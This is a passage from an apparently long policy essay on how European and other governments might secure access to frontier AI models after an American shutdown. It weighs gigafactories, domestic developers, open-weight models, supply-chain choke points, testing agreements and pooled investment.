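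Competitors used the episode in their advertising. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising access without borders, and Japan's Sakana AI promoted its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. But training such a model takes longer than a day, so the shutdown can have influenced only the marketing and perhaps the release dates.

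European officials were still citing the affair six months later. On 4 December, Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, gave it as an example of the danger of relying on outside suppliers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The bank requires all data used in its AI systems to stay in the EU. This rule protects the data but would not guarantee continued access to an American model.

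### Computing power at home

A government with data centres on its territory can decide who gets computing time in a crisis, but it still needs chips and a model to run on them.

The EU has the most elaborate programme. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running advanced models. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* reports that three would be large and four medium, each medium one having at least three times the computing power of Jupiter, Europe's largest supercomputer. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this was firm at the launch.

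By late October nobody had bid, and the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December (Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías*, 2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports another extension, to 30 December, for the group of sites Spain is competing for, apparently the large ones. Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) gives a deadline of 4 February 2027 for the medium sites. Bidders often wait until the last weeks, so the lack of offers in October proves little, but the repeated extensions suggest that investors are finding the projects hard to put together.

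The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the first phase running within 18 months. That schedule looks optimistic given Poland's experience. The country's data-centre association told Rzeczpospolita that an average project there takes 49 months, including about 25 for permits, appeals and approvals.

Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies would build and operate the gigafactories, and the EU's supercomputing body and 18 member states would buy computing time on them. Spain's government belongs to the consortium that hopes to build one in Spain, so it would probably have a say in running it. A host government outside the consortium could regulate the site and give it orders in an emergency, but would otherwise be at most a customer. The Commission has signed letters of intent for hardware with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so the US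 government could block delivery of the chips.

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, recommended on 30 November that Europe raise its share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030 (Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*). Al Bayan gives his target as 36 gigawatts, compared with one or two today. On those figures, Europe would have to increase its capacity at least 18-fold in about four years. At the Polish pace, a data centre begun in January 2027 would not open until February 2031.

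Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, mainly to support British AI companies. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power in a single year. The unit can help a specialised company grow and stay in Britain, but it can't finance a frontier developer.

The Gulf states have more money and energy. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The first 200 megawatts are planned for 2026. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The United Arab Emirates gets a lot of computing power, but it needs American permission to buy the chips and American companies to run the site. It has less control over Stargate UAE than it would have over a smaller data centre with a local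 operator.

### A domestic developer

A government has more control if a local company trains the model. Mistral, which develops the Large 4 model, is based in Paris, so France could inspect it, block its sale to a foreign buyer, or require it to serve the French state first. No foreign government could switch off a Mistral model that was already running on French servers. But Mistral trains on Nvidia chips, so the United States could slow its next model.

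European developers lag behind American and Chinese ones. In June Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). A government that made its agencies use a weaker domestic model would gain a secure supply but lose capability. The weaker model may be good enough for translating letters, but in cyber defence an attacker with a better model can exploit flaws that the weaker one misses.

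A domestic developer also needs customers. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, and its chief executive said the switch halved Ecosia's costs and the new models worked better overall, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Directorul general Mistral*. If other European companies do the same, the state will have to pay for the domestic alternative through subsidies or public contracts.

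Germany wants to help set up at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030. Having several would protect governments from the failure or sale of any one of them, and from a supplier that knew it was the only choice.

### Open-weight models run locally

The cheapest way to protect supply is to run an open-weight model on local servers, because nobody can withdraw it. Singapore's national model and the Emirati K2-Think both build on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from China's Alibaba. So does a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published two days after the June shutdown.

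A government that has its own copy of an open-weight model is safe from a cut-off but still depends on foreign developers for the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder against counting on companies to keep publishing weights. Beijing could also restrict the export of future Chinese models. Some officials in Washington have considered curbs on open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, though the administration left these models out of its testing framework.

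A country that uses an open-weight model also cannot control who else has the capability, because any other government or criminal can download the same model. In cyber operations, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, so a country that relies on them alone will face attackers with newer tools for part of every year.

### A national data centre and its foreign off switches

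Suppose Portugal builds a national data centre with 20,000 Nvidia chips. It licenses an American model for its tax office and hospitals, and the developer agrees to install the weights on Portuguese servers. An American company runs the building. Other states could interfere at these points:

| Point in the chain | State that could stop it | How | How soon Portugal would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
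| Chip production | Netherlands | Refuse TSMC new lithography machines or servicing | Months to years |
| Chip production | China | Blockade Taiwan or withhold rare earths | Weeks to months |
| Chip delivery | United States | Impose a licence requirement, as it did for Malaysia in November | Before the centre opens |
| Repairs and software updates | United States | Forbid Nvidia to supply them | Months |
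| Delivery of the weights | United States | Require a licence for the transfer | Before the model runs |
| Use of the installed model | United States, if the software needs regular permission from the developer | Order the developer to withhold permission | Hours or days |
| New versions of the model | United States | Forbid the developer to send them | As better models appear elsewhere |
| Operation of the building | United States, if its law reaches the operator | Order the company to leave | Hours or days |
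| Electricity | Spain, the only country connected to Portugal's grid | Cut the connection | At once, if Portuguese plants cannot cover the loss |

Portugal could remove the fastest ways to shut down the data centre from abroad by hiring a local operator, refusing software that needs foreign permission to run, and keeping enough power stations ready. The grid is a weakness, since a blackout in April 2025 spread across Spain and Portugal. Spare chips would keep the centre running longer without American supplies.

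The installed weights would be the hardest condition to obtain, because developers guard them closely and export law probably treats giving them to a foreigner as a release of technology. Portugal would more likely get hosted access, which the United States can end within hours. It would then need a backup, an open-weight model already downloaded, tested and connected to the tax office's systems. A cut-off would set its agencies back by several months of progress if they had this backup, but otherwise they would have to stop using AI or improvise a replacement.

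### How allies get access to restricted models

Britain has gained early access to frontier models because its AI Security Institute (AISI) offers developers useful expert testing, often before release. AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

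That arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to some US organisations. The company also announced that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad, according to the Greek news site Enikos. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had nevertheless tested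 GPT-6 Astra before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). AISI has at least kept its access to OpenAI's models. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack with the usual safeguards turned off (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve the test, which AISI had spent five months building and securing.

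Britain can learn what attackers may soon be able to do by testing a model, but British hospitals could use the model to find flaws in their own systems only if they were among the trusted partners that receive covered models early. When the White House finished its framework in August, it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify, and neither the EU nor Britain would comment to Axios. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Because the framework's text is secret, an ally cannot check whether a refusal comes from the rules, an official's preference or the developer's caution.

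Parliament could require developers to give AISI access to any model they sell in Britain. But because the British market is small, a developer might keep its model out of Britain rather than comply. A British law also could not protect a company that the US government had forbidden to share its model.

### Bargaining for access

The US government made allies its own offer in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It promised American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an AI alliance, and it expected key allies to adopt matching export controls (MeriTalk's *White House Proposes NATO-Style AI Alliance*). Members would probably get a steadier supply, but they would give up some of their freedom to trade with China. The plan as reported contains no guarantee against another order like the one in June.

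Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build models to compete with Fable 5. In The Decoder he recommends that Europe instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The threats matter most because a contract with Anthropic would not override an American export order. Only a promise from the US government could do that, and a later president might break it.

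The Netherlands is one of the few countries that could back up such a threat. Chipmakers have no substitute for ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export them. But blocking sales of new machines would take a long time to hurt American AI companies, because TSMC and Intel would keep making chips on the ones they already have. Stopping spare parts and servicing would work faster. Either step would also leave Europe short of chips, and the United States could retaliate, since ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego. The Dutch government could hardly take such steps in response to losing Fable 5 for a few weeks.

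The Dutch have better prospects in negotiations over China. Washington wants them to restrict ASML's older machines as well, and they could ask for guaranteed access to models in return. The MATCH Act would weaken their position, because the United States could then restrict those machines without Dutch consent.

China has shown that control of a supply chain can change American policy. It refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a new rule extending its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China could threaten to keep escalating, which a country the size of the Netherlands could not do alone.

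The policy writer Anton Leicht sees another source of leverage in Europe's factories, which have engineering knowledge and data that American developers lack. He wants Europe to combine these with American models. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra calls this a recipe for further capture. In a second essay, *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, she attacks *Europe 2031*, a scenario by AI researchers, for implying that Europe should give almost anything for access, including cheap energy and quick permits for American data centres.

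Caffarra's objection is strongest on timing. An American order can cut off a factory's access to a hosted model within hours, while a developer that loses access to the factory's data can keep using its existing model. Leicht's plan would give Europe real leverage only if its data became as hard to replace as ASML's machines.

### Independence or pooled capacity

To make sure no one abroad could cut off its AI, a country would need its own models, chips, chipmaking machines and power supply. No country has all of these at the frontier, and even the United States depends on TSMC for chips and ASML for chipmaking machines. Most proposals are therefore more limited and call for a European frontier model that might still run on foreign chips.

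In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, Keynes mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for a frontier model, and suggests the idea is unrealistic. The annual cost would be about €267 billion. That is more than a fifth of the Netherlands' national output, a share no government could spend. It is about 1.4% of the EU's output, less than its members spend on defence. On these numbers, most individual states could not afford a frontier model, but the EU could if its members agreed to pay.

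Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", in which countries invest jointly in models, chip design and efficient computing. They could share the cost, the researchers and the best sites for cheap power, and as a larger group they would also bargain better with Nvidia and the US government.

Snabe replies that Europe should fund specialised models for industry, where European companies have unique data and costs are lower, rather than try to match American and Chinese frontier models at any price (Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*). He chairs Siemens, which could benefit from such a policy, and the European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry after complaints about possible conflicts of interest. He may still be right about economic growth, but his approach would offer less protection against a cut-off, because many industrial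 systems would rely on a general model made elsewhere. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls it a "total trap" to build on models that others control, though his company would gain from the alternative.

Pooling also has political drawbacks. A shared laboratory would need rules on who gets the model first, whether the armed forces may use it, and who can stop a release. Each member would depend partly on the other members instead of on Washington, and some of them might elect governments hostile to the project. Smaller states may accept this because they would at least have a vote.

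Airbus is a less encouraging precedent for reducing dependence on foreign models than its admirers suggest. France and Germany founded it in 1970, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. It also remained subject to American export rules. In 2016 it needed licences from the US Treasury to sell aircraft to Iran because the planes contained American parts.
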